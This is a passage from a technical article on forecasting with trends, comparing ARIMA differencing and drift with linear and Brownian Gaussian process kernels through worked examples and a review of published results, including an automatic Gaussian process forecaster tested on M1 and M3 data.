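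Other programs have different rules. *ARIMA_PLUS* also considers drift only when d is 1, but uses AIC instead of AICc to decide whether to include it. According to Oracle, the automatic setting in its Predictor software leaves out the constant whenever the model uses differencing. With one difference, Predictor's long-run forecast is therefore flat by default, even if the series has been rising steadily.

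### What each choice means for the long-run forecast

*Constants and ARIMA models in R*, an article by Hyndman reposted on R-bloggers, describes the shape that a non-seasonal forecast approaches as the horizon grows.

| d | Without a constant | With a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Zero | The mean of the series |
| 1 | A flat line at a level set by the last few observations | A line whose slope is the average change |
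| 2 | A line whose height and slope depend on the last few observations | A quadratic curve (auto.arima does not allow this) |

An undifferenced model with a constant behaves like the squared exponential kernel far from the data, since both return to an average.

Even with p and q set to zero, these choices can double the forecast at time 5 for the five-point series. With one difference and no drift, the forecast is the last observation, 9. With one difference and drift, it rises by the average change of 1.75 at each of the three steps, to 9 + 3 × 1.75 = 14.25. With two differences and no constant, it rises by the latest change of 3 at each step, to 9 + 3 × 3 = 18.

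| Model | Forecast at time 5 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No difference, constant mean | 5.00 | −0.9 to 10.9 |
| One difference, no drift | 9.00 | 2.4 to 15.6 |
| One difference with drift | 14.25 | 10.0 to 18.5 |
| Two differences, no constant | 18.00 | 7.6 to 28.4 |
| Gaussian process, linear kernel | 12.73 | 9.1 to 16.4 |

The ARIMA intervals use error variances estimated from the five points and include the uncertainty in the mean or drift. The Gaussian process interval assumes a noise variance of 1, so the widths are only roughly comparable. Among the ARIMA models, the twice-differenced model has by far the widest interval because each shock changes the slope as well as the level, and the effect on the slope accumulates. Its forecast is also sensitive to the last observation. If that observation had been 8 instead of 9, the forecast would have fallen by 4, to 14, and the forecast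 with drift by only 1.75.

For seasonal models, the same table applies with d + D in place of d. A model with one first difference and one seasonal difference therefore has a long-run slope without any constant. In the R package's manual, an example for the model-fitting function fits such a model, ARIMA(0, 1, 1)(0, 1, 1), to the logarithm of the airline passenger series. Its forecasts can keep rising from year to year without a drift term.

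### US electricity generation

For the 55 yearly observations of US net electricity generation from 1949 to 2003, auto.arima selects ARIMA(2, 1, 2) with a drift of 66.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The standard error of the drift is 7.6, so the estimate is almost nine standard errors from zero.

The drift is the average yearly change, not the constant c in the model's equation. With autoregressive coefficients of −1.30 and −0.43, c would be about 181, so reading c as the yearly growth would give a figure almost three times too large.

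The forecast rises unevenly at first. It is 3,969 billion kilowatt-hours for 2004 and hardly changes in 2005, then rises by 127 in 2006 and by 15 in 2007. The rises alternate because the negative autoregressive coefficients make a small rise likely to follow a large one. The swings fade as the yearly rises approach 66.2, and the forecast reaches 4,529 by 2013. Without drift, the yearly changes would approach zero and the forecast would level off.

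An automatic exponential smoothing model, which updates its estimate of the slope as new observations arrive, estimates that the same series rises by 52.3 a year. Its forecast for 2013 is 4,371, or 158 lower. The two methods fit the past about equally well, so comparing their fit is little help in choosing which slope to extend.

The algorithm's choices for three other series show that a differenced model need not have drift.

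| Series | Selected model | Drift | Long-run forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ten-year bond yields, monthly | ARIMA(0, 1, 1) | No | Flat |
| US electricity generation, yearly | ARIMA(2, 1, 2) | Yes | Rising line |
| UK car production, quarterly | ARIMA(1, 0, 1)(1, 1, 2) | No | Repeating yearly pattern |
| Visitors to Australia, monthly, in logarithms | ARIMA(1, 0, 1)(0, 1, 2) | Yes | Rising line with a yearly pattern |

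Each model contains exactly one difference, either first or seasonal, but only two of the four have a long-run slope.

### Does auto.arima add a linear trend to 40% of monthly series?

According to Corani and colleagues, roughly 40% of the M3 competition's monthly series get a linear trend from auto.arima, which they say it introduces by differencing the data once. That would be about 570 of the 1,428 monthly series. They mention this when explaining why their automatic Gaussian process forecaster includes a linear kernel.

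The statement equates a first difference with a linear trend. For monthly data, a model can include a first difference without producing sloping forecasts, or produce sloping forecasts without a first difference.

| First differences (d) | Seasonal differences (D) | Drift | Does the long-run forecast slope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No | No |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | No | No |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
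| 1 | 1 | Not allowed | Yes |

The 40% would include series like the bond yields (first row), whose forecast is flat, and exclude series like the Australian visitors (fourth row), whose forecast rises. The share of series with a sloping forecast could therefore be higher or lower than 40%.

Corani and colleagues do not say how many of the differenced series kept a drift term, and no such count for M3 seems to have been published. Using data from the larger M4 competition, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, regressed the logarithm of each value on the logarithm of the previous one and found coefficients clustered near one for yearly, monthly and even hourly data. Such coefficients mean that levels persist, which makes differencing likely. They do not show how often drift is present, because a random walk without drift, whose best forecast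 is flat, also has a coefficient near one.

The missing count would be easy to produce because the M3 data and the program are both public. It would involve running auto.arima on every monthly series and counting the models that have either two differences in total or one difference with drift. The result would depend on the package version, because the change to seasonal differencing in version 8.3 can replace a first difference with a seasonal difference, or the reverse. Some drift terms would also be selected by chance, because the AICc penalizes extra parameters only lightly.

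Until someone does this, the 40% is best read as the share of series for which the program took a first difference. It shows that many monthly series have a changing level, which supports a linear kernel less strongly than the original wording suggests. The case for including the kernel does not depend on the exact share, because fitting can shrink the slope variance towards zero for any series without a trend.

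## When differencing and a linear term agree

A least-squares line forecasts 13.50 for time 5 in the five-point series, and a random walk with drift forecasts 14.25. Both methods are special cases of one model and differ in a single coefficient, which barely changes the estimated slope but greatly changes the width of long-range intervals.

### A fitted line as an ARIMA model

Take a line plus white noise, y_t = a + bt + ε_t, and subtract the previous observation from each one:

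y′_t = b + ε_t − ε_{t−1}

Differencing cancels the intercept and leaves the slope b as a constant. Each noise term appears in two consecutive differences with opposite signs, because an observation that is too high by chance makes one change too large and the next too small. The original series therefore follows an ARIMA(0, 1, 1) model with drift b and moving-average coefficient θ₁ = −1. A random walk with drift is the same model with θ₁ = 0.

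Differencing loses no information about the slope as long as the forecaster keeps the coefficient of −1. The best estimate of the drift is then a weighted average of the changes, with weight 6j(n − j)/(n(n² − 1)) on the j-th change. For the changes 1, 2, 1 and 3, the weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives 1.7, the least-squares slope. The forecast also matches the least-squares forecast. The model treats part of the last observation as noise, so the forecast starts from the fitted line's height at time 2, which is 8.4, and three steps later reaches 8.4 + 3 × 1.7 = 13.50.

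If the drift has a normal prior with variance 1 and the noise variance is also 1, the drift estimate shrinks to 17/11 and the forecast to 12.73, the same values the linear kernel gives. In general, a linear kernel with a very large intercept variance is the same model as an ARIMA(0, 1, 1) with a moving-average coefficient of −1 and the same prior on its drift as the linear kernel has on its slope.

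### Why auto.arima cannot select the line

A coefficient of −1 is on the boundary of the values that ARIMA programs normally accept. Inside the boundary, a program can calculate the latest error from past observations, with weights that shrink toward zero as the observations get older. On the boundary the weights do not shrink, because even the oldest observations help to estimate a fixed line.

Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, reject models close to this boundary or to the limit of stationarity. With one moving-average term, they check the root −1/θ₁. The current minimum of 1.01 rules out any coefficient between about −0.99 and −1.

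A small gap between the coefficient and −1 is harmless. With a coefficient of −0.99 and known parameters, the forecast variance is only 1% higher at a horizon of 100 than at a horizon of 1, so the model is almost a fixed line. The problem arises when the estimated coefficient is exactly −1, which often happens when the series does follow a line.

For the five-point series, the likelihood of the four changes is highest when the coefficient is exactly −1, where they are about 2.8 times as probable as under the best random walk with drift. The program would discard the model with this coefficient instead of moving the coefficient back to −0.99, and would have to choose another model, such as the random walk.

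### Random walks as Gaussian processes

The same family of models has a simple description in terms of kernels. Let W(t) be a random walk that starts at zero and receives an independent shock with variance v_s at each step. By time t it has accumulated t shocks. Its values at two times share the shocks up to the earlier time and no others, so

Cov(W(t), W(t')) = v_s min(t, t')

This is the Brownian kernel, named after the continuous-time version of a random walk. Adding an independent line with uncertain height and slope gives the kernel

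k(t, t') = v_a + v_b tt' + v_s min(t, t')

for times from zero onwards. The first two terms are the linear kernel, so a random walk with uncertain drift is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel plus a Brownian one. If time zero is the first observation, there is no measurement noise, and the slope and shock variances are both 1, the estimated drift in the example is 7/(4 + 1) = 1.4 instead of 1.75. The forecast is 9 + 3 × 1.4 = 13.2.

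With noise of variance σ² added to each observation, the changes have variance v_s + 2σ² and neighbouring changes have covariance −σ². An ARIMA(0, 1, 1) with drift has the same covariances if

v_s/σ² = (1 + θ₁)²/(−θ₁)

The ratio of shock variance to noise variance therefore determines where a series falls between a fixed line and a random walk. The following results are for the five-point series with very large intercept and slope variances.

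| Shock variance | Noise variance | Moving-average coefficient | Slope | Forecast at time 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.70 | 13.50 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.38 | 1.71 | 13.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 | 14.25 |

This family excludes positive moving-average coefficients. They describe series in which one large rise tends to follow another, whereas measurement noise has the opposite effect.

Two differences correspond to an integrated random walk, in which the slope itself takes a random walk. A shock at step j changes every later slope, so by time t it has moved the series by t − j + 1 times its own size. With shocks of variance v_s, the kernel is

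k(t, t') = v_s Σ (t − j + 1)(t' − j + 1), summed over j = 1, ..., min(t, t')

The variance at times 1, 2 and 3 is 1, 5 and 14 times v_s. In continuous time the sum becomes m²(3M − m)/6, where m is the earlier time and M the later one. Adding a linear kernel to this one allows for an uncertain starting height and slope.

Grigorievskiy and Karhunen (2016), in *Gaussian Process Kernels for Popular State-Space Time Series Models*, derive the kernel of a general model in which both the level and the slope receive shocks. Setting both shock variances to zero gives Bayesian linear regression, and setting only the slope's shock variance to zero gives the random walk with uncertain drift. They tested the kernel on two artificial series of 100 points. The first had no shocks, and the fitted model was correctly close to a fixed line, with shock variances of about 0.00000006 for the level and 0.0008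 for the slope. In the second, every variance was 1, and the estimates were 1.5 for the level shocks, 3.2 for the slope shocks and 1.4 for the noise.

The variance of the initial slope was much harder to estimate, because each series has only one initial slope. The true variance was 1 in both series, but the estimates were 0.09 and 0.0000002.

The models in the paper also have a state-space form, which updates the current level and slope with each observation. A program using this form can process n observations in time proportional to n instead of n³. On measurements of the Nile's water level, Grigorievskiy and Karhunen obtained the same results with the state-space form as with standard Gaussian process regression.

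### Two estimates of the slope

The average change, (9 − 2)/4 = 1.75, depends only on the first and last observations, whereas the least-squares slope of 1.70 uses all five.

Which estimate is more precise depends on the process. If the series is a line plus noise, the end-point slope has n(n + 1)/(6(n − 1)) times the variance of the least-squares slope, which is 1.25 times for five observations and 8.7 times for fifty. If the series is a random walk with drift, the end-point slope is more precise, but the least-squares slope has only 4% more variance for five observations, 18% more for fifty and never more than 20%. A forecaster who only wants a slope and does not know which process applies therefore risks less with least squares.

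Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, tested the usual standard errors on simulated series of 100 observations, with growth of 2.5% per period and an error standard deviation of 5%. A difference-stationary series has a stochastic trend, as a random walk with drift does, and a trend-stationary series varies around a fixed line. Clements and Hendry fitted both models to both kinds of series and compared the standard error from the usual formula with the actual spread of the estimates.

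| True process | Fitted model | Average reported standard error (percentage points) | Actual standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line plus noise | Line | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Line plus noise | Random walk with drift | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Random walk with drift | Random walk with drift | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Random walk with drift | Line | 0.04 | 0.51 |

Using the wrong model makes the reported error inaccurate. When the data follow a line, differencing them makes the reported error about ten times too large, because the errors in the changes mostly cancel and the formula doesn't account for this. When the data follow a random walk, fitting a line makes the reported error about twelve times too small, because the residuals stay on the same side of the line for long runs and the formula assumes they are independent.

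The difference between the slopes also explains little of the difference between the forecasts. Over three steps, a slope of 1.75 instead of 1.70 adds only 0.15. The other 0.60 comes from the starting point, because the random walk continues from the last observation of 9 and the line continues from its fitted value of 8.4.

### How forecast variance grows with the horizon

Suppose first that the forecaster knows every parameter. A forecast from a fixed line is wrong only by the noise in the future observation, so its variance is σ² at every horizon h. A random walk with drift accumulates h new shocks before the forecast date, so its variance is hσ². The general ARIMA(0, 1, 1) is in between, because each new error has a permanent effect of 1 + θ₁ times its size:

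σ²(1 + (h − 1)(1 + θ₁)²)

Under two differences with no other terms, the shocks count once, twice, three times and so on, according to how long they have had to act. The variance is

σ²(1² + 2² + ... + h²) = σ²h(h + 1)(2h + 1)/6

Having to estimate the slope adds to these variances. For a sample of T observations, Clements and Hendry derive these approximate variances:

line plus noise: σ²(1 + 4/T + 12h/T² + 12h²/T³)

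random walk with drift: σ²(h + h²/T)

The table gives the variances for 100 observations and an error variance of 1. The twice-differenced model has no slope parameter to estimate.

| Horizon | Line plus noise | Random walk with drift | Two differences, no constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 11 | 385 |
| 100 | 1.28 | 200 | 338,350 |

The last column looks absurd partly because every column uses the same error variance. A series that needs two differences usually has much smaller shocks, but its forecast intervals still widen fastest.

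In both estimated models, the forecast variance eventually grows with the square of the horizon. Sampson concluded in 1991 that the two are indistinguishable at very long horizons. Clements and Hendry confirm the algebra but show that the result holds only if the sample size stays fixed as the horizon grows. Even then, the forecast variances differ greatly in size. With equal error variances, the ratio of the two forecast variances approaches T²/12, which is about 833 for 100 observations.

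*The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models*, a Southern Methodist University teaching note that compares deterministic and stochastic trends, says most economists find the deterministic model's constant-width interval too optimistic. In their experience, outcomes fall outside it much more than 5% of the time, especially at long horizons.

### The cost of choosing the wrong trend

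These variances assume that each model is true for its own series. A forecaster has one series and two candidate models, so Clements and Hendry consider it more useful to ask how much less accurate the wrong model is on the same data.

Suppose the series is a line plus noise of variance σ², and the forecaster uses a random walk with the correct drift. The forecast starts from the last observation, which contains noise, so the expected squared error is 2σ² instead of σ² at every horizon. If the series is a random walk, a forecast from a fitted line ignores the possibly large gap between the line and the last observation.

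With estimated parameters and 100 observations, their formulas give the following ratios of the wrong model's expected squared error to the right model's.

| Horizon | Truth is a line, forecaster uses a random walk with drift | Truth is a random walk with drift, forecaster uses a line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 1.3 |

Differencing is much safer for forecasting the next few steps. When the horizon is as long as the sample, fitting a line is safer, because the drift estimate wastes information if the data really follow a line, and fitting a line loses little accuracy if they don't. Most business forecasts have short horizons, which favours differencing. This comparison covers only point forecasts, and the wrong model can still give a badly misleading interval.

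The choice between differencing and a linear term matters less when the two processes resemble each other. Clements and Hendry simulated a linear trend in which 90% of each departure from the line carried over to the next step. With fewer than 50 observations, the random walk with drift forecast better than the correct model, which has three coefficients to estimate instead of one. They also simulated an ARIMA(0, 1, 1) process with a moving-average coefficient of −0.9, close to the boundary. There, the fitted line was more accurate with fewer than 100 observations, although it was the wrong model.

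They also compared the models on UK net national income from 1870 to 1993. In forecasts from four different years, the line did better 100 and 75 years ahead, and the random walk did better 50 and 25 years ahead. The line's intervals were generally too narrow and the random walk's too wide. This is a single series, and few forecasters need a horizon of 75 years, but the pattern resembles the one in the table.

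### Visitors to Australia

*Stochastic and deterministic trends*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, fits both kinds of trend to the annual number of international visitors to Australia from 1980 to 2010. The deterministic model is a line with autocorrelated errors and the stochastic one is an ARIMA(0, 1, 1) with drift, so both are more complex than the models above.

| | Deterministic trend | Stochastic trend |
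|---|---|---|
| Growth per year (millions) | 0.171 | 0.173 |
| Standard error of growth | 0.009 | 0.039 |
| Error variance | 0.0298 | 0.0338 |
| Other coefficients | Autoregressive: 1.11, −0.38 | Moving average: 0.30 |

The growth estimates are almost identical, but the standard error is more than four times as large under the stochastic trend. The coefficients imply similar 95% intervals one year ahead, about ±0.34 million visitors for the deterministic trend and ±0.36 million for the stochastic one. Ten years ahead they are ±0.62 million and ±1.45 million, ignoring uncertainty about the growth rate. The interval almost stops widening under the deterministic trend because departures from the line die out within a few years, but it keeps widening under the stochastic trend because every shock lasts.

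Hyndman and Athanasopoulos recommend the stochastic trend as safer, especially at long horizons, because a deterministic trend assumes the slope will never change, whereas a stochastic trend treats past growth only as an average. The drift in an ARIMA(0, 1, 1) is also constant, though. The stochastic trend's forecast interval is wider because shocks to the level are permanent and can push growth over any particular decade well above or below the average. For the long-run growth rate itself to change, the model would need shocks to the slope, as in the integrated random walk.

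The same caution applies to a Gaussian process with only a linear kernel and noise, which is a deterministic-trend model. Adding a squared exponential kernel allows temporary departures from the line, as the autocorrelated errors do in the first model. Modelling permanent shocks requires a Brownian kernel or something similar.

### Can the data settle the question?

*Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series* (Nelson and Plosser, 1982) argued that many US economic series have stochastic trends. According to Simkins, in *Business cycles, trends, and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, Nelson and Plosser reached this conclusion with Dickey–Fuller tests and preferred difference-stationary models to simple trend-stationary ones. If output follows a fixed line, it tends to return to that line after a recession, whereas if it follows a random walk with drift, the loss lowers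 the forecast for every later year.

A Dickey–Fuller test takes the random walk as its null hypothesis, so failing to reject it may only mean that the sample is too small. Rudebusch (1992), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, re-examined Nelson and Plosser's evidence by fitting the rival models to the same data and working out how the tests behave in small samples from each. The models described very different economies, but the tests had little power to distinguish between them.

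If departures from a line shrink by 10% per step, each takes almost seven steps to halve, so even 100 observations contain only a few complete returns to the line. A random walk can produce a similar number of apparent returns by chance. In the five-point example, the likelihood favoured the line by a factor of only 2.8, which would not persuade anyone with good reason to expect permanent shocks.

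The result can also depend on the shape of trend that the test assumes. Simkins cites several later papers in which describing the deterministic trend differently significantly changed the conclusion. A series that looks like a random walk when the only alternative is a straight line may look trend-stationary when the alternative is more flexible.

*Unit Roots in Macroeconomic Time Series*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, argues that US output probably has both kinds of component, and that the useful question is how large each one is. In the combined kernel, their relative size corresponds to the ratio of shock variance to noise variance. The paper concludes that the sizes cannot be estimated accurately from existing data. For regressions with trending series, it suggests that whether to difference may not matter much if the residuals have no autocorrelation.

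Weak tests can still help a forecaster. Clements and Hendry report simulations by Diebold and Kilian in which testing before choosing a model gave better forecasts than always differencing. When a test wrongly classifies a very persistent series as a random walk, the forecast is often nearly as good. Knowledge of the subject can also help. In an example from *Deterministic versus stochastic trends*, a guide from Utrecht University, a researcher studying a learning curve expects a random walk to suit the mixture of remembering and forgetting better than a fixed curve. The guide advises checking the data as well, because the two treatments can give quite different results.

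### Does too much differencing do harm?

Hyndman and Khandakar prefer to difference as little as possible. They argue that unnecessary differencing worsens forecasts and widens prediction intervals, and cite a 1994 paper by Smith and Yadav in support. They also cite a paper by David Hendry for the opposite view.

Smith and Yadav (1994) examined the mistake of taking a full difference of a series that is only fractionally integrated. Shocks to such a series fade much more slowly than in an ordinary autoregression. The paper supports the general warning about differencing, but it does not measure the harm from differencing a straight line.

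That loss of accuracy depends on what the forecaster does afterwards. Differencing a linear trend and leaving out the moving-average term doubles the expected squared error at short horizons, but including the term with a coefficient of −1 removes the loss. An unnecessary second difference does more harm. If the series is a random walk with known drift, the correct forecast has an error variance of hσ² at horizon h. Differencing twice and extending the latest change raises this to (h + h²)σ², which is 11 times as large at a horizon of 10.

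In *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, Hendry (1997) accepts that differencing has no rationale when the model is correctly specified. But he argues that economic models never are, and that the worst forecasting errors come from unexpected shifts in the level around which the data vary. A differenced model starts from the latest observation, so it adapts at once to a shift that has already happened.

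Suppose a series follows a straight line without noise for 50 observations, then jumps permanently by 10 just before the fifty-first. Refitting both models to all 51 observations gives these errors.

| Horizon | Least-squares line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 too low | 0.2 too high |
| 10 | 9.0 too low | 2.0 too high |
| 50 | 8.1 too low | 10.0 too high |

The line hardly moves, because one observation has little influence on it. The random walk starts from the right level, but the jump also raises its average change by 0.2, and that error accumulates. Beyond a horizon of about 41, the random walk forecasts worse than the line.

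If the jump was a measurement error and the series then returns to its old line, the fitted line forecasts better. Its next forecast is only 0.8 too high, while the random walk's is 10.2 too high. The dispute is therefore partly about whether lasting shifts or measurement errors are more common in the data. Hendry had national economies in mind, where policies and institutions change permanently. The fitted line might well do better on a series of noisy sensor readings. Neither model protects against a shift that occurs after the forecast is made.

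With a Gaussian process that combines linear and Brownian kernels with noise, the forecaster does not have to choose between differencing and a linear term in advance. A surprising observation moves the forecast part of the way toward the new value, by an amount that depends on the ratio of shock variance to noise variance. The forecaster still has to estimate that ratio, usually from a single series.

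### A linear kernel on the previous value

In all these models the input to the kernel is time. Some Gaussian process models use the previous value of the series instead, and a linear kernel then means something different.

Kitagawa (2025), in *Gaussian Process State-Space Modeling and Particle Filtering for Time Series Decomposition*, models an unobserved trend x_n as

x_n = f(x_{n−1}) + v_n

where v_n is a random shock and f is a Gaussian process. The data are the trend plus noise. With the linear kernel k(x, x') = xx', every function f is a straight line through zero, f(x) = wx, so the model is x_n = wx_{n−1} + v_n. This is an autoregression. If w is between 0 and 1, forecasts decay towards zero, and if w is 1 they are flat. If w is greater than 1 they grow exponentially. None of these is a sloping straight line in time.

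The five-point series shows how large the difference can be. If we ignore measurement noise, use each value to predict the next, and set both the prior variance of w and the shock variance to 1, the estimate of w is 105/75 = 1.4. Applying it three times to the last value gives a forecast of 9 × 1.4³ ≈ 24.7. Subtracting the average of 5 first, as in the earlier examples, changes the estimate to 10/15 and the forecast to 5 + 4 × (2/3)³ ≈ 6.2. The same kernel and data therefore produce either explosive growth or a return to the mean, depending on which value is treated as zero.

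Kitagawa applied the method to daily maximum temperatures in Tokyo and compared it with two standard trend models. The first-order model is a random walk observed with noise, and the second-order model is an integrated random walk observed with noise.

| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Linear kernel on the previous value | −1220.2 |
| Linear + squared exponential | −1220.6 |
| First-order trend model | −1224.3 |
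| Squared exponential | −1225.2 |
| Linear kernel, two-dimensional trend | −1243.1 |
| Second-order trend model | −1255.6 |

The linear kernel has the highest score, which is evidence for an autoregression, not evidence that temperature forecasts need a linear trend. The comparison does not test forecasting, because Kitagawa estimated the parameters by maximising the likelihood of the same data. The Gaussian processes learned f from a trend that the second-order model had already extracted, not from the raw series.

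With a squared exponential kernel, the estimate of f still returns to the prior mean, but here it does so at values that the series has rarely visited, whatever the date. In an artificial example from the same paper, the true f is a curve and few of the training values are above 3. Above 3, the squared exponential estimate falls towards zero, while the estimate from the sum of linear and squared exponential kernels stays closer to the true curve. A steadily growing series keeps reaching rarely visited values, so a model with only the squared exponential kernel can fail on it even one step ahead.

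## An automatic Gaussian process forecaster and its test results

A company with thousands of series to forecast cannot choose kernels for each one by hand. Corani and colleagues' model, published at a European machine-learning conference in 2021, uses the same sum of kernels for every series. The sum includes a linear kernel, and fitting determines how much each kernel contributes.

### Five kernels and their priors

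The model adds a periodic kernel with a period of one year, a linear kernel, a squared exponential kernel and two spectral mixture components. A spectral mixture component is a squared exponential kernel multiplied by a cosine:

k(t, t') = s² exp(−(t − t')²/2ℓ²) cos((t − t')/τ)

Its functions are waves with period 2πτ, and their height and timing change over about one length-scale, ℓ. Time is in years, and the program scales each series to mean zero and variance one before fitting.

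With the noise variance, there are twelve settings to estimate, often from fewer than 100 observations. Corani and colleagues therefore give each setting a log-normal prior, meaning its logarithm has a normal distribution. To find suitable priors, they fitted a hierarchical model to 350 monthly series from the M3 competition. The model treats the settings of each series as draws from common distributions, which it estimates from all the series together.

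| Setting | Prior median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Every variance, including slope and noise | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Squared exponential length-scale (years) | 3.0 | 15.4 |
| Periodic length-scale | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| First spectral mixture: ℓ, τ (years) | 0.5, 1.7 | 2.5, 8.6 |
| Second spectral mixture: ℓ, τ (years) | 3.0, 5.0 | 15.4, 25.8 |

At the median settings, the two cosines have periods of about 11 and 31 years, much longer than the length-scales of 0.5 and 3 years. Both spectral mixture components therefore behave almost like squared exponential kernels, so only the linear kernel can continue a rise or fall for many years.

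All six variances share one prior, although only the slope variance depends on the unit of time. The shared prior happens to suit the slope because time is in years. A straight line through 115 monthly observations, scaled to variance one, has a squared slope of 0.13 per year squared, close to the prior median of 0.2. But because the prior is shared, the 350 series did not provide a separate estimate of how much slopes vary between series.

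For each new series, the program looks for the settings with the highest posterior density, which is proportional to the prior density times the marginal likelihood. The optimisation uses a single starting point and usually takes less than a second.

### Can the linear part switch off?

If a series has no trend, the linear kernel should have no effect. Corani and colleagues rely on automatic relevance determination, where fitting gives an unneeded component a tiny variance or a very long length-scale, so its functions hardly vary. The linear kernel has no length-scale, so fitting can remove its effect only by shrinking its slope variance.

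The log-normal prior works against this. For a slope variance v, its density is proportional to

exp(−(log v + 1.5)²/2)/v

which falls to zero as v approaches zero. The density is highest at about 0.08. It is nine times lower at 0.01 and about 17,000 times lower at 0.001. The estimated slope variance can therefore never be exactly zero, however flat the series.

If a series of 115 monthly observations is pure noise with variance 1 and has a least-squares slope of exactly zero, maximising the marginal likelihood in a model with only a linear kernel and noise would set the slope variance to zero. With the log-normal prior, the estimated variance is 0.05, so the kernel still allows slopes of around 0.2 per year.

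This hardly affects the forecast, because 115 observations determine the slope well under either setting. The linear kernel remains in the model but has almost no effect, since the estimated slope is still zero and uncertainty about it widens the interval 18 months ahead by only about 2%.

The prior matters more when a series has a slight slope by chance. If the least-squares slope is one standard error from zero, the marginal likelihood alone would give a flat forecast. With the prior, this simple model keeps about 98% of the slope, which changes the 18-month-ahead forecast by about 0.2 standard deviations of the series. The full model would probably shrink the slope further, because its smooth components can account for part of a slow rise.

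For a short series with a clear trend, the same prior moderates the slope variance. Suppose the five observations in the running example are a year apart and the model again has only a linear kernel and noise. Maximising the marginal likelihood alone gave a slope variance of 2.79, and adding the prior lowers this to 1.02 in the original units. The forecast at time 5 falls from 13.21 to 12.74, almost the same as with the original slope variance of 1.

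### Results on the M1 and M3 competitions

Corani and colleagues tested the model on 2,654 series from the M1 and M3 forecasting competitions, leaving out the 350 they had used to set the priors. They compared it with auto.arima and ets, an automatic exponential smoothing program from the same R package. They also tested their model without priors, choosing the settings by marginal likelihood alone. Every method forecast the last 18 months of each monthly series and the last eight quarters of each quarterly one.

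The table gives the median absolute error, in standard deviations of the training data. An asterisk marks a result significantly worse than that of the model with priors.

| Data | Series | Typical training length | With priors | ets | auto.arima | Without priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 monthly | 617 | 66 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.62\* | 0.72\* |
| M1 quarterly | 203 | 40 | 0.57 | 0.63\* | 0.62\* | 0.75\* |
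| M3 monthly | 1,078 | 115 | 0.48 | 0.51\* | 0.51\* | 0.59\* |
| M3 quarterly | 756 | 44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.54\* |

On the M3 monthly data, the model's error is about 6% lower than either rival's. On the M3 quarterly data, both rivals have slightly lower errors, but the difference is not significant. The model's test log-likelihood on the quarterly data is significantly better, at −0.85 against −0.90 for ets and −0.94 for auto.arima, so it describes the uncertainty in those series better than its rivals do.

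The priors make a larger difference than the choice between the model and its rivals. Without them, the M3 monthly error rises from 0.48 to 0.59, and the model does worse than both rivals on all four data sets. Removing the priors harms the forecast intervals even more. On the M1 quarterly series, the shortest, the log-likelihood falls from −1.07 to −2.66. If the intervals had widened to match the larger errors, it would have fallen by only about 0.3, so most of the drop comes from intervals that are too narrow.

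The M3 monthly comparison gives the model a slight advantage, because its priors come from series in the same competition. The M1 results are a better test of whether the priors work on other data. On M1, the model performs as well as ets on monthly series and clearly better than both competing methods on quarterly ones, although all 350 series used to learn the priors were monthly.

### Household electricity demand

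Corani and colleagues also forecast the electricity demand of 370 Portuguese households. They combined the readings into six-hour steps, trained the model on 250 days and forecast the next 10.5 days. The model needed a second periodic kernel to represent both the daily and weekly cycles, but they kept the same priors. They compared the model with TBATS, an exponential smoothing method for several seasonal cycles, and Prophet, a forecasting program from Facebook.

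| Measure | Gaussian process | TBATS | Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median absolute error | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| CRPS | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Test log-likelihood | −0.37 | −0.60 | −0.49 |

The differences are all significant, and they show that the model adapts well to a new kind of seasonality. They provide little evidence about how it handles trend, because the forecasts cover a short time compared with the training data. Even if a household's demand had risen in a straight line for 250 days, it would rise by only another 0.15 standard deviations by the end of the test. The equivalent figure for a typical M3 monthly series is 0.54.

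### What the tests leave open

Every version of the model tested includes the linear kernel, so the results measure the value of the priors and of the whole model, but not the kernel's own contribution. The reason given for including the kernel is that auto.arima takes first differences of about 40% of M3 monthly series, which does not measure that contribution either.

Removing the linear kernel can greatly change a forecast. Suppose the five observations are a year apart, all the variances are equal and the other settings are at their prior medians. The full sum of kernels forecasts 11.65 at time 5. Without the linear kernel, the forecast is 6.28, because the remaining kernels pull it back towards the average of 5.

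A fair test would also refit the other settings after removing the linear kernel. A longer length-scale might then recover much of the difference, as it did in Kitagawa's gap-filling experiment. This is easier over the M3 monthly horizon of 18 months, which is only half the median length-scale of the squared exponential kernel, so the correlation at that distance is still 0.88. The linear kernel might therefore add little to the scores in these tests but still matter for forecasts several years ahead.

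The experiment would be easy to run, because Corani and colleagues supplied their code and data and each fit takes about a second. It would involve removing the linear kernel, refitting every series, and comparing the errors separately at each horizon and for series with and without a clear trend.

### A forecaster that can drop the linear kernel

*Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery* (Saad, Patton and colleagues, 2023) describes AutoGP, a program that learns which kernels to use as well as their settings. It builds candidate kernels from linear, periodic and other basic kernels by adding them, multiplying them or switching from one to another at a particular date. As it reads more of the series, it replaces, adds and removes parts of the candidates. Its forecast is a weighted average over a collection of these candidates.

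In AutoGP a candidate may have no linear kernel, so a log-normal prior on the kernel's settings does not force a small slope variance into every model. The weights also give the probability that a component is present, so a forecaster can see how strongly the data support a linear kernel instead of judging from the size of a variance.

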